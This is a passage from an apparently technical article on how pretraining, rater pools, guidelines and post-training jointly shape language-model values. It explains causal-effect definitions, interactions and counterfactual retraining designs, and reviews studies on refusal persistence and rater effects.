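In the standard recipe, the pretrained network directly affects the candidate responses, the reward model's starting weights and the policy's starting point. Raters, guidelines and candidates jointly determine the labels. The labels are used to train the reward model, which then shapes the final model.

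Changing the rater pool or the guidelines can therefore affect the final model only through the labels, while changing the pretrained network affects it in three ways. Fixing one of these does not fix the other two. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work on the bias that a pretrained model passes on through the penalty for drift, and point out that fixing this solves only half the problem because reward models inherit biases too.

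Real training recipes can have more causal links. OpenAI hired InstructGPT's raters partly for agreeing with its researchers, so with different guidelines it might have hired different raters. When a developer repeats the cycle of rating and training, the raters also influence the model that writes the next candidate responses.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, drew a smaller causal graph for cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Its causes are pretraining, fine-tuning data and the random seed. These affect the model's answers through a hidden tendency, which they assume comes mainly from pretraining. The graph has no raters, guidelines or reward model, so experiments based on it can't measure their effects.

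### Four effects

The *total effect* of changing a factor is the change in the outcome when every later step is free to respond. A *controlled direct effect* is the change when the developer fixes an intermediate step at a chosen level. Let $Y(p,m)$ be the outcome with rater pool $p$ and an intermediate step at level $m$, and let $M(p)$ be the level that the step reaches by itself with that pool. The effects of replacing pool 1 with pool 2 are then

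$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(p_2, M(p_2)) - Y(p_1, M(p_1))\big]$$

$$\mathrm{CDE}(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(p_2, m) - Y(p_1, m)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over seeds.

Controlled direct effects go back to a 1992 paper by Robins and Greenland. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) illustrates how they differ from total effects, using the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. Many of the patients take aspirin, which may strengthen or weaken the drug. We need the drug's total effect to decide whether it helps people as they actually use it, but we need its effects with and without aspirin to decide whether doctors should encourage aspirin during treatment.

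*Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) notes that there is one controlled direct effect for each level of the intermediate step. Pearl advises choosing the level that matches the policy under consideration.

The *interaction* between two changes and the *average effect* over a declared set of settings (the main effect of the earlier sections) answer two more questions. In the worked example, each of the four effects justifies a different sentence about replacing pool 1 with pool 2:

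| Effect | Sentence it justifies |
|---|---|
| Total effect | With base A and the vague guideline, the new pool raises the share of answers that take the stance by 3 points. |
| Controlled direct effect | With base A and the vague guideline, but candidates as varied as base B's, the new pool raises it by 22 points. |
| Interaction | Under the vague guideline, the new pool raises it by 67 points more on base B than on base A. |
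| Average effect | Over both base models and both guidelines, weighted equally, the new pool raises it by 23 points. |

With nine-tenths of the models on base B, the average effect would be 40 points instead of 23.

### Giving base A better candidates

Suppose the developer keeps A as the starting model, with log-odds of −2.94, but collects candidates elsewhere, which raises coverage from 0.185 to base B's 0.875. With pool 1 the final log-odds are −2.94 + 0.875 × (−2) = −4.69, or 1%. With pool 2 they are −2.94 + 0.875 × 2 = −1.19, or 23%, which is 22 points higher.

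| Coverage of the candidate sets | Pool 1, final % | Pool 2, final % | Effect of changing the pool (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.185 (A's own candidates) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 15 | 13 |
| 0.875 (as varied as B's) | 1 | 23 | 22 |

Pool 1's result falls as coverage rises, because raters who dislike the stance also need a choice before they can reject it.

Both 3 and 22 are correct. A developer who will keep sampling candidates from A should expect 3 points, and one who plans to collect them from more varied sources should expect 22. The middle row is a better guess for a developer who plans to ask A for four diverse answers at once, since Zhang and colleagues reached 60% coverage of traditional answers that way. They also ran training with ordinary and diverse candidates, which measured the kind of effect calculated here.

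In a single round of training, the model writes the candidates before any rater sees them, so raters have no effect on them. Coverage is then not an intermediate step between raters and the final model. Even so, the effect of the raters can depend on the level at which we fix coverage if the two interact, as *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) explains.

Over several rounds, the candidates become an intermediate step when each round's candidates come from the latest model, and the gap between the two pools on base A grows to more than 80 points after five rounds. If the developer instead drew every round's candidates from the original base A, coverage would stay at 0.185 and the gap would be 24 points (1% with pool 1 and 25% with pool 2). The larger gap is the total effect of the pool, and the smaller one is its controlled direct effect.

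In real training, too, a step's measured effect depends on how researchers fix the other steps. In most of their experiments, Liu and colleagues trained every stage before the last on an even mix of two groups' opinions, so those results show the last stage's effect on a nearly neutral model. In another experiment, they started with eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of SFT could bring any of them to equal agreement with both parties if 40–60% of its examples were Democratic. DPO on an even mix left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach balance. A developer who wants to correct a partisan model with DPO would therefore learn little from tests on neutral ones.

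### Why "what share comes from raters?" names none of these effects

Each of the four effects is a comparison of two options under stated conditions. The question "What share of the model's values comes from raters?" leaves out both the alternative to the raters and the conditions. These omissions would matter little if effects were additive, because the same number would then hold under all conditions.

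*Causal mediation analysis with double machine learning* (2020) points out that, when there are interactions, subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect generally doesn't give the *indirect effect*, the part that passes through the fixed step. The subtraction would work if there were no interactions.

With pool 2 and the vague guideline, switching from base A to base B raises the result by 78 points, from 7% to 85%. The switch changes two things at once, because base B starts from a higher rate and also writes more varied candidates. To separate their contributions, we need two more models. One starts from A but learns from candidates as varied as B's, and reaches 23%. The other starts from B but learns from candidates as uniform as A's, and reaches 59%.

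The higher starting rate alone therefore adds 52 points, the better candidates alone add 16, and the remaining 10 appear only when both change. VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, described in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, counts such points separately, but it also requires a reference level for the intermediate step, and that level is arbitrary. With coverage fixed at A's level, the direct effect of the starting rate is 52 points, or 67% of the total. With coverage fixed at B's level, it is 62 points, or 79%.

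Percentages from the decomposition can also overlap. Under the formulas in *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, the 10 points count towards both the percentage that passes through the intermediate step and the percentage due to interaction. With coverage fixed at A's level, 67% of the base model's effect is direct, 33% passes through the candidates and 13% is due to interaction, which add up to 113%.

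In medicine, researchers also usually can't observe the two extra cases. Pearl explains that finding out how much aspirin a patient would take both with and without the drug means testing the same patient twice, which is rarely feasible. For this reason, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents an alternative view that admits only effects some experiment could measure, and this view has no indirect effect. Language models are easier to study, because a developer can save the candidates that A wrote, have raters compare them and train B on the result. But training the two extra models only measures the 10 points more exactly. It doesn't show whether to credit them to the starting rate or to the candidates. Shapley values would split them equally between the two, by convention.

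Some questions close to the original one do have answers. One is "How much would the model's answers about immigration change if pool 2 replaced pool 1, with base A, the vague guideline and candidates that A writes itself?" This question specifies the two options, the settings of the other factors, the source of the candidates and the outcome.

The design of an experiment determines which of these questions it can answer. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes three versions of an Arabic–English model: a baseline, one with new SFT examples but the baseline's preference stage, and one with new data in both stages. Comparing the first two gives the effect of the new SFT examples with the preference data fixed. Comparing the last two gives the effect of the new preference pairs on a model already trained on the new examples. Calculating the interaction between the two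 changes would require a fourth version with only the new preference pairs.

### The case for a single ranking

Developers with a limited budget and regulators who must write one rule for many companies need to know whether to look first at pretraining data, raters or guidelines. A list of effects under different conditions doesn't tell them, so they have good reason to be impatient with conditional answers. According to Huang and Cai, knowing where a behaviour comes from is useful in practice because its origin determines where training can intervene.

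Researchers have published rankings of how much different training stages affect models. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on each of two instruction datasets and found that pretraining shaped cognitive biases more than the instruction data did. Bhatia and colleagues concluded that SFT determines a model's values more than preference training does. Liu and colleagues found that how far models exaggerate the majority opinion in their data depends more on the sequence of post-training methods than on the base model.

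Together, these rankings form a circle, with pretraining mattering more than SFT data, SFT more than preference training, and the choice of methods after SFT more than the base model. They don't contradict one another, because the three studies measured different outcomes and varied different things. Itzhak and colleagues, for example, had no preference stage. The evidence behind a ranking can also be modest. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how cleanly models fall into groups, Itzhak and colleagues' experiment scored 0.10 when models were grouped by base model and 0.03 when they were grouped by instruction data. Their two base models, OLMo and T5, also differ in architecture, so the result may not be due to pretraining text alone.

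If a ranking is needed, it is best to rank the changes open to a particular developer. In the worked table, replacing the base model changes the result more than replacing the raters or the guidelines for seven of the eight models. The exception is the model with base B, pool 1 and the vague guideline, where new raters add 70 points, the specific guideline adds 46, and switching to base A subtracts 11. A regulator might reasonably accept the rule that the base model matters most, but the developer of the eighth model, by following it, would spend its money on the change with the smallest effect, which also moves the result in the opposite direction from the other two.

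The seven-out-of-eight result also depends on the options compared. If the two base models had started at 45% and 50% instead of 5% and 50%, the choice of base model would have ranked much lower. Anyone who reports a ranking should therefore list the options compared and the settings covered. This requires no extra analysis, because they already had to choose both to produce the ranking.

A ranking for one outcome can also mislead about another. Huang and Cai found that how much models give in to users depends mostly on pretraining, but models built on the same base can give in on different moral stories. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the checkpoint from the previous training stage identified the stories on which the final model gives in most with 90% precision, compared with 50% for a model with the same base but different post-training. An auditor who tests one model therefore may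 not be able to apply the results to others built on the same base.

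## Retraining experiments that can support a causal claim

A question that names two options and the conditions can be tested directly by training the model both ways and comparing the results. This method is called *counterfactual retraining*. The developer changes one ingredient, keeps the rest the same and trains again to see what would have happened. The table lists five designs, from least to most demanding.

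| Design | What the developer changes | What stays the same | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One preference dataset on several base models | The network that learns from the labels | Candidates, labels, training method | Direct effect of the base model, with the labels fixed |
| Candidate pools exchanged between base models and relabelled | The model that writes the candidates | Starting network, raters, guidelines | Effect of the candidates on a given starting model |
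| Reward model built on a different base from the policy's | The reward model's pretrained network | Labels, candidates, the policy's starting point | Effect of pretraining through the reward model alone |
| Branches forked from one checkpoint | A stretch of pretraining text | All earlier and later training | Effect of that text, with the later data fixed |
| Full crossing | Base model, rater pool and guidelines | Training method | Every effect and interaction among the options included |

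### One dataset, several base models

This design needs no new ratings, because the developer can train several base models on the same public preference dataset. Christian and colleagues, for example, trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical comparisons. Repeating the training with a second dataset also shows how much the dataset's effect depends on the base model.

Liu and colleagues took this design furthest. They crossed 11 mixtures of two groups' opinions with three base models, five training paths and three ways of dividing the public (by party, education and religion), which makes 495 combinations. On questions that the training data didn't cover, a model's leaning followed the mixture between 30% and 70% but levelled off outside that range. An experiment comparing only 80% with 90% would therefore have found almost no effect on those questions. The labels were the majority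 answers of survey groups, so no rater read guidelines or chose among a model's own responses.

The design estimates the effect of replacing a whole network. Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, size and tokenizer as well as in pretraining text, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. It also leaves out the base model's influence on the candidate responses, so a developer who collects new comparisons from each base model should expect a different gap between the models.

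Comparing released models that share a base takes even less compute, but is riskier. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 70B with Hermes 3.1, which another developer built on the same base weights. Their preferences over 15 outcomes had a correlation of only 0.05, while Llama's correlations with three unrelated models were 0.57 to 0.60. This is weak evidence that post-training outweighs pretraining, because Hermes gave a usable answer in only 37.1% of calls and its correlation with every other model was 0.26 or lower. Noise of this kind pulls any correlation towards zero, so we can learn little from this comparison about how much the shared base matters.

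### Exchanging the candidates

In this design, base A and base B each write candidates for the same prompts, and the same raters judge both sets under the same guidelines. The developer then trains each base on each set, so two of the four models learn from the other base's candidates. As in the worked example, these two models let the developer separate the effect of the starting network from that of the candidates.

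Raters have to label each new pool of responses from scratch, because a label applies only to the responses it compares. Researchers can save money by stopping at the reward model, which costs less to train than a policy. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) varied the distribution of candidate responses, trained reward models on the resulting comparisons and averaged some results over ten seeds. On safety tasks, keeping more mediocre responses in the pool improved accuracy, which the paper attributes to more comparisons between harmful and acceptable answers. The experiment doesn't show how much a policy trained on those rewards would change.

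Exchanging candidates can also change things the experiment is meant to hold constant. If DPO trains base A on text that A would rarely write, the reference probabilities are unreliable. Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the preferred responses first, but that changes the starting model. If all the traditional answers come from B, raters who prefer tradition also reward B's phrasing, and the trained model may pick up either the traditional views or the phrasing.

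Existing comparisons can rarely replace new ones. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out that developers often collect preference data selectively, which makes causal effects hard to identify. For example, a company might send raters only the prompts on which users complained about its current model. Raters would then judge a second model's responses on prompts selected for the first model's weaknesses.

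### Reward models from another family

A developer can isolate the influence of pretraining on the reward by training two reward models on the same labels, one built on A and one on B, and using each to train both policies. Christian and colleagues trained such reward models but did not train a language model against them.

The four combinations also test the log-odds formula. If it holds, changing the reward model should shift both policies by the same amount in log-odds. Suppose the A-based reward model adds 0.2 to the log-odds of a stance and the B-based one adds 1. A policy that starts at 5% ends at 6% or 13%, and one that starts at 50% ends at 55% or 73%. The gap between the reward models is much larger for the second policy in percentage points, but it is 0.8 in log-odds for both. If the two policies' gaps clearly differed in log-odds, the effects of reward model and policy wouldn't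 be additive even on the scale where theory predicts they are.

DPO can't be used because it has no separate reward model. Reinforcement learning can be, but in the experiments of Bhatia and colleagues, PPO barely changed most stances. An experiment might therefore find no difference between reward models because the penalty for drift kept the policy close to its starting point. Reward models also differ in accuracy, and a less accurate one may move the policy less in every direction. The developer should compare the reward models' accuracy on held-out labels before attributing a difference between the resulting policies to the reward models' values.

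### Branches from one checkpoint

Changing the pretraining text normally requires pretraining again from the start. Researchers can use less compute by forking, which means copying a checkpoint from partway through pretraining, continuing each copy on different text, and then putting all the copies through the same later training. Because the copies share an architecture, a tokenizer and their earlier training, this design can separate the effect of the text from the effects of those features.

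Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, forked Ai2's OLMo-2-1B, a model with one billion parameters, after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. Each of six branches read another 500 million tokens, about 1% of what came before. The sources were:

- educational web text;
- web text with a different filter;
- mathematical web pages;
- synthetic educational text;
- normative text, including OpenAI's Model Spec and surveys of users' values;
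- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them.

All six models then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The researchers repeated SFT, DPO and evaluation with three seeds.

After SFT, no branch differed significantly from the safety branch in how often it refused harmful requests. The safety branch refused 88.2% and the web branch 89.5%. DPO, which here rewarded general helpfulness, then removed much of this refusal behavior. The table gives the drop in refusal rate, in percentage points, on three sets of harmful requests.

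| Test set | Web text | Safety text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The 8.2-point interaction between pretraining text and preference training measures how much the effect of DPO depends on the text. The safety branch began 1.3 points below the web branch and finished about 7 points above it. Even if we treat the starting scores as equal, no strictly increasing change of scale removes the interaction, because the starting scores would stay equal and the final scores would stay different. A developer who tested the branches after SFT would have concluded that the final window didn't matter.

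The measured benefit of the safety text also depended on the comparison. A branch trained on no extra text before SFT lost 37.8 points. The safety text reduced the loss by 13.8 points compared with that branch, but by only 8.2 points compared with a branch trained on ordinary web text.

Most of the other text had little effect. Filtered web text and mathematics gave no protection, and synthetic educational text helped on one test set but hardly on another. The normative text contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, yet its effect was close to zero overall, positive on some tests and negative on others. Lu and colleagues suggest that the critiques of unsafe answers mattered more than the refusal phrases, but their experiments don't identify a mechanism.

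To test whether the safety text had to come last, the researchers trained two branches on the same two windows of text in opposite orders. When filtered web text came first and safety text last, DPO removed 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on the three test sets. In the other order, it removed 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7. A complete list of a model's pretraining documents therefore wouldn't be enough to predict how it responds to feedback, because their order also matters.

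The pattern also appeared with a different training method, GRPO, which Lu and colleagues used to teach the web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. With DPO on about 20,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, refusal fell 9.1 points in the web branch and 6.8 in the safety branch. That gap was smaller than with UltraFeedback, but the dataset was smaller too, so the change in the gap can't be attributed to the raters.

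A replication on Pythia-1B, a model from another family, used a fork at about 50 billion tokens. Under DPO, the web branch lost 25.3 points and the safety branch lost 10.5. The branches started at different levels (84.3% and 79.6%), so Lu and colleagues treat the result only as supporting evidence.

The effect weakened when the fork came later. On prompts not filtered for overlap with the safety text, the protection was 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens, 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 500-million-token window equaled 1%, 0.1% and 0.0125% of the text before each fork. Shrinking the window at the 49-billion fork also weakened the effect. A window of 50 million tokens still gave a clear signal, but 5 million gave almost none, so the window's share of the text seems to matter. Nobody has tested a 1% window at the 4-trillion fork, which would take about 40 billion tokens, or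 more than 180 passes through the 219 million unique tokens of safety text.

For questions about values, the experiment's main limit is that it measures refusal. The safety branch also refused more harmless or borderline requests, so it did not become better at judging harm. Lu and colleagues also tested values and sycophancy, but the value tests showed no consistent direction, and the branches' ranking on sycophancy changed with the scoring method. They conclude that the effect is specific to refusal. Models this small may also be poor subjects for such tests. After SFT and after DPO, the branches scored about 25% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, which is no better than guessing.

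The three seeds also cover only the stages from SFT onwards, so the reported spread leaves out chance differences in each branch's extra pretraining. These differences may not be small, since in the T5 experiments, reward models from different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about the best response.

### Changing the raters

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied the raters and what the developer did with their ratings, whereas a fork changes pretraining and keeps the raters the same. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of these ratings. GPT-4o-mini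 scored the models' answers and agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

| Experiment | Options | Result, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Rater group | Women or men; liberals or conservatives; White or Black raters | Toxicity 3.5 lower with women's ratings than men's; emotional awareness 4.9 higher with liberals' than conservatives' and 4.6 higher with White than Black raters' |
| Rating scale | Five, three or two levels | Toxicity fell by 24.2, 22.5 or 19.8 |
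| Disagreement | Keep all ratings; average them; majority vote; one rating at random; only unanimous ratings | Toxicity fell by 24.2, 22.9, 15.8, 14.6 or 3.9 |
| Algorithm, training on both qualities | DPO or GRPO | Toxicity fell by 15.9 or 2.0 |

Ali and colleagues describe the study as jointly varying the raters and the technical design, but it consists of four separate experiments. The models that learned from different rater groups all used DPO, the five-point scale and every rating, so the results can't show whether the difference between women's and men's ratings would shrink under a majority vote. The study did test each option on all seven models. It pooled the results across models with a method that allows the true effect to vary between them, so the figures in the table are average effects. The researchers report that the rater-group effects were consistent across the seven models.

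All raters saw the same prompts, candidate responses and definitions of the five qualities. The prompts concerned gender, and Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored wrote every response. The researchers chose this model because it has no safety filtering and they wanted raters to see a wide range of problematic answers. This gave the raters something to disagree about, so a company whose model almost never writes toxic text might find that changing its raters has a smaller effect.

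Ways of handling disagreement are hard to compare because they also change the amount of training data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of responses, so training only on unanimous ratings uses roughly 260 of the 1,761 responses. A majority vote turns three ratings into one label. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, which may be right, but separating this from the effect of more data would require a test with equal numbers of training examples. They did give the demographic groups equal numbers of ratings.

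All seven models learned from the same raters, so their agreement doesn't show that the effect of rater group would recur with new raters either. Each person rated only five responses, so the women and the men probably didn't judge exactly the same responses. Another sample of raters could produce a different gap, however many models the researchers trained on this sample.

### Crossing everything, and what happens when cells are missing

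No published experiment appears to have crossed base model, rater pool and guidelines and trained a model for each combination. Liu and colleagues crossed opinion mixtures, base models and training methods, but not guidelines. Ali and colleagues crossed rater groups with base models, but used a single set of definitions.

Crossing two base models, two rater pools and two versions of the guidelines requires training eight models. If each base model writes its own candidate responses, the experiment also needs eight sets of labels, because each pool has to judge each base model's responses under each version. Raters can't forget guidelines they have read, so the developer should split each pool at random between the vague and the specific version. Using one shared set of candidates halves the labelling, but the experiment then doesn't measure how the base model affects what raters see.

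Researchers often save money by training only half of the combinations. Statisticians call this a *fractional design*, and it works well when interactions are small. Suppose a developer trains these four models from the worked table:

| Base model | Rater pool | Guidelines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Vague | 7% |
| A | 1 | Specific | 5% |
| B | 1 | Vague | 15% |
| B | 2 | Specific | 79% |

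The specific guideline adds 10 points in the full table but seems to add 31 in this design, where the models with it average 42% and those with the vague one average 11%. The estimates differ even though the design looks balanced, with each base model, pool and guideline appearing twice and each pair of options appearing once.

The other 21 points come from the interaction between base model and pool. In these four models, the specific guideline appears only with base A and pool 1 or with base B and pool 2. These combinations exceed the additive prediction by 10.5 points each, while the models with the vague guideline fall short of it by the same amount. The other half of the table has the opposite pairing, which gives an effect of 10 − 21 = −11 points. Two careful researchers, each with half of the table, would disagree about whether the specific guideline raises or lowers the result.

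More seeds wouldn't help, because the error isn't random. With 24 runs, the estimate of the guideline's average effect has the same sampling variance whether the runs cover four combinations with six seeds each or eight combinations with three seeds each. Skipping combinations therefore saves only the labelling and setup that each one needs.

### How many seeds

Suppose the result for one combination varies between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the developer trains $n$ seeds. The average for that combination has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Subtracting one independent average from another adds their variances. A simple difference uses two averages and an interaction uses four:

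$$\mathrm{Var}(y_1 - y_0) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\big[(y_{11}-y_{01})-(y_{10}-y_{00})\big] = \frac{4\sigma^2}{n}$$

A two-way interaction uses four averages, while a simple difference uses two, so the interaction has twice the variance and a standard error about 1.4 times as large. A three-way interaction uses eight averages and has four times the variance of a simple difference.

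Suppose three seeds per model, or six runs, are just enough to detect a difference between two models. An interaction of the same size needs six seeds in each of four models, or 24 runs. An interaction half that size needs 24 seeds in each, or 96 runs. An experiment that can detect the effect of changing raters may therefore be far too small to show whether that effect depends on the base model. Failing to find an interaction in such an experiment is poor evidence of additivity.

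At OLMo's late fork, at 504 billion tokens, the protection was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 between seeds. With three seeds the standard error is 2.6, so the result is compatible with no effect and with an effect as large as the 9.1 points at the early fork. Nine seeds would reduce the standard error to 1.5.

With the same budget, some researchers test more settings instead of running several seeds in each. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) repeats each comparison in four combinations of model and dataset. In all four, giving more weight to preferred responses made the models fit human preferences better but made ordinary human-written responses less probable under the model. A consistent direction across settings is good evidence for a general effect. But with one run per setting, a difference between settings could be an interaction or chance.

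### Estimating the effects without retraining

Since retraining is expensive, researchers have looked for ways to predict its result. *Influence functions* estimate how a trained model would change if the developer removed particular training examples. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, give the standard estimate for removing a group $S$ from $N$ examples:

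$$\hat{\mathcal I}(S) = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} \sum_{i \in S} u_i, \qquad u_i = H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

Here $f$ is the outcome of interest, $\hat\theta$ is the trained model's weights, $\ell(z_i,\hat\theta)$ is the training loss on example $z_i$, and $H$ describes the curvature of the total loss. Each $u_i$ approximates how the weights would shift without example $i$, up to the factor $1/N$. The method estimates a group's effect by summing over its members, so its estimates are additive by construction. Heo and colleagues stress that this additivity comes from the approximation, and that the effects of actual retraining need not add up. When standard influence functions are used to divide credit among groups of data, the shares therefore add up even if the real effects do not.

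Redundant examples show why this matters. If two examples teach the same thing, removing either one changes little, because the other remains, but removing both may change a lot. The sum of the separate effects is then too small. When the developer adds the examples instead, the sum is too large. Heo and colleagues correct for this by adding a term for each pair of examples:

$$\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j \in S} u_i^{\top} H_f\, u_j$$

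$H_f$ is the curvature of the outcome. The term is positive when two examples push the model in the same direction and negative when they push it in opposite directions.

Across six small models and datasets, the corrected estimate's ranking of the effects of removing groups correlated better with actual retraining than the standard estimate's did, by up to 0.67. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples. Average scores over seven tasks were 66.9 with examples chosen by the corrected method, 63.0 with random examples and 57.3 with examples chosen by the standard method. The standard method, which ignores interactions, therefore chose worse data than random selection did. The researchers checked their estimates against retraining only on small models, the largest of them an image classifier, and none of the tasks concerned values.

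To build a datamodel, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a regression that predicts the outcome from which examples each subset contained. The regression is usually linear, so it assumes additivity, but its errors can reveal when that assumption fails. *Understanding influence functions and datamodels via harmonic analysis* (Saunshi et al., 2022) shows how to estimate the error of the best linear datamodel without fitting it.

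The idea works for the eight models in the worked table as well. Choose every ingredient of one model by tossing a coin. Build a second model by copying each choice with probability $\rho$ and tossing again otherwise. Without seed noise, the correlation between the two results over many such pairs is

$$W_1\rho + W_2\rho^2 + W_3\rho^3$$

where $W_1$ is the variance share of the three main effects together, $W_2$ that of the two-way interactions and $W_3$ that of the three-way interaction. If the effects were additive, the correlation would equal $\rho$. In the worked table the shares are 80%, 16% and 3.5%, so at $\rho = 0.5$ the correlation is 0.45 instead of 0.5. Detecting so small a gap would take many pairs of models, which makes the test better suited to thousands of training examples than to three ingredients.

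Newer work values whole sources of preference data. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) does this for nine parts of UltraFeedback. Nine sources can form 512 coalitions and be trained on in 362,880 orders, so calculating exact values would exceed most budgets. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) gives examples different weights when training reward models. These methods help developers choose data for a target, but they treat the labels as fixed, and a new rater pool or guideline would change the labels. Influence functions can approximate relabelling as removing one comparison and adding its reverse, but they can't predict which comparisons new raters would reverse.

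An AI model can simulate raters by producing the labels itself. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) took existing response pairs from six preference datasets and had a Qwen model estimate, for each of 66 values, how likely someone committed to that value would be to prefer either response, or neither. A developer can create 66 rater pools this way, all judging the same candidate responses, for the cost of running a model instead of collecting ratings. The developer still has to train a model on each set of labels.

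Experiments with simulated raters can show how training responds to a given pattern of preferences, but not whether real people have that pattern. In the media-bias experiment, AI ratings of individual articles correlated only weakly to moderately with human ones, and changing the definition shifted the AI ratings more than the human ones. An experiment with simulated raters could therefore overstate the effect of guidelines. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) trained models on human-annotated and GPT-annotated preferences. In most cases, the models trained on human annotations were at least as accurate at simulating the values of people in different countries. That result can be attributed to the raters only if both datasets contain the same prompts and candidates.

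### Open models and the question of size

The designs outsiders can use depend on how much of a model is public. Llama, Gemma and Qwen have public weights, so outsiders can train them on common datasets, exchange their candidate responses and combine their reward models. Forking a pretraining run also requires checkpoints from partway through it, which OLMo and Pythia provide along with the pretraining text.

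Ai2 also releases OLMo's preference data, so researchers can repeat a real developer's training step with extra preference pairs added. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) did this with 120,000 pairs from the OLMo-2-1B mix. The added pairs rewarded replies in the user's variety of English, such as African American English or Singlish. Adding 1,000 or 5,000 pairs made no measurable difference, and replies moved towards the user's variety only with the largest number tested.

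Small models make it practical to do many training runs, and some of the results probably apply to larger models. The finding that interactions exist is the most likely to carry over, because the reasons for them don't depend on size. Raters see only what a model writes, and labels leave much of what it learns undetermined. The direction of an effect is less certain, though the protective effect of safety text appeared in two families of small models.

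The size of an effect is the result least likely to transfer to other models. In OLMo, the protection shrank to about half a point in the fork closest to a fully trained model, at 4 trillion tokens, and all of these models had only one billion parameters. In the midtraining experiments, GLM-4.5-Air gained more from reading the charter than the smaller Gemma 3, but the two also differ in architecture and earlier training. A company that wants to know how much its own raters matter will have to train its own models, or at least repeat the experiment at several sizes before extrapolating.
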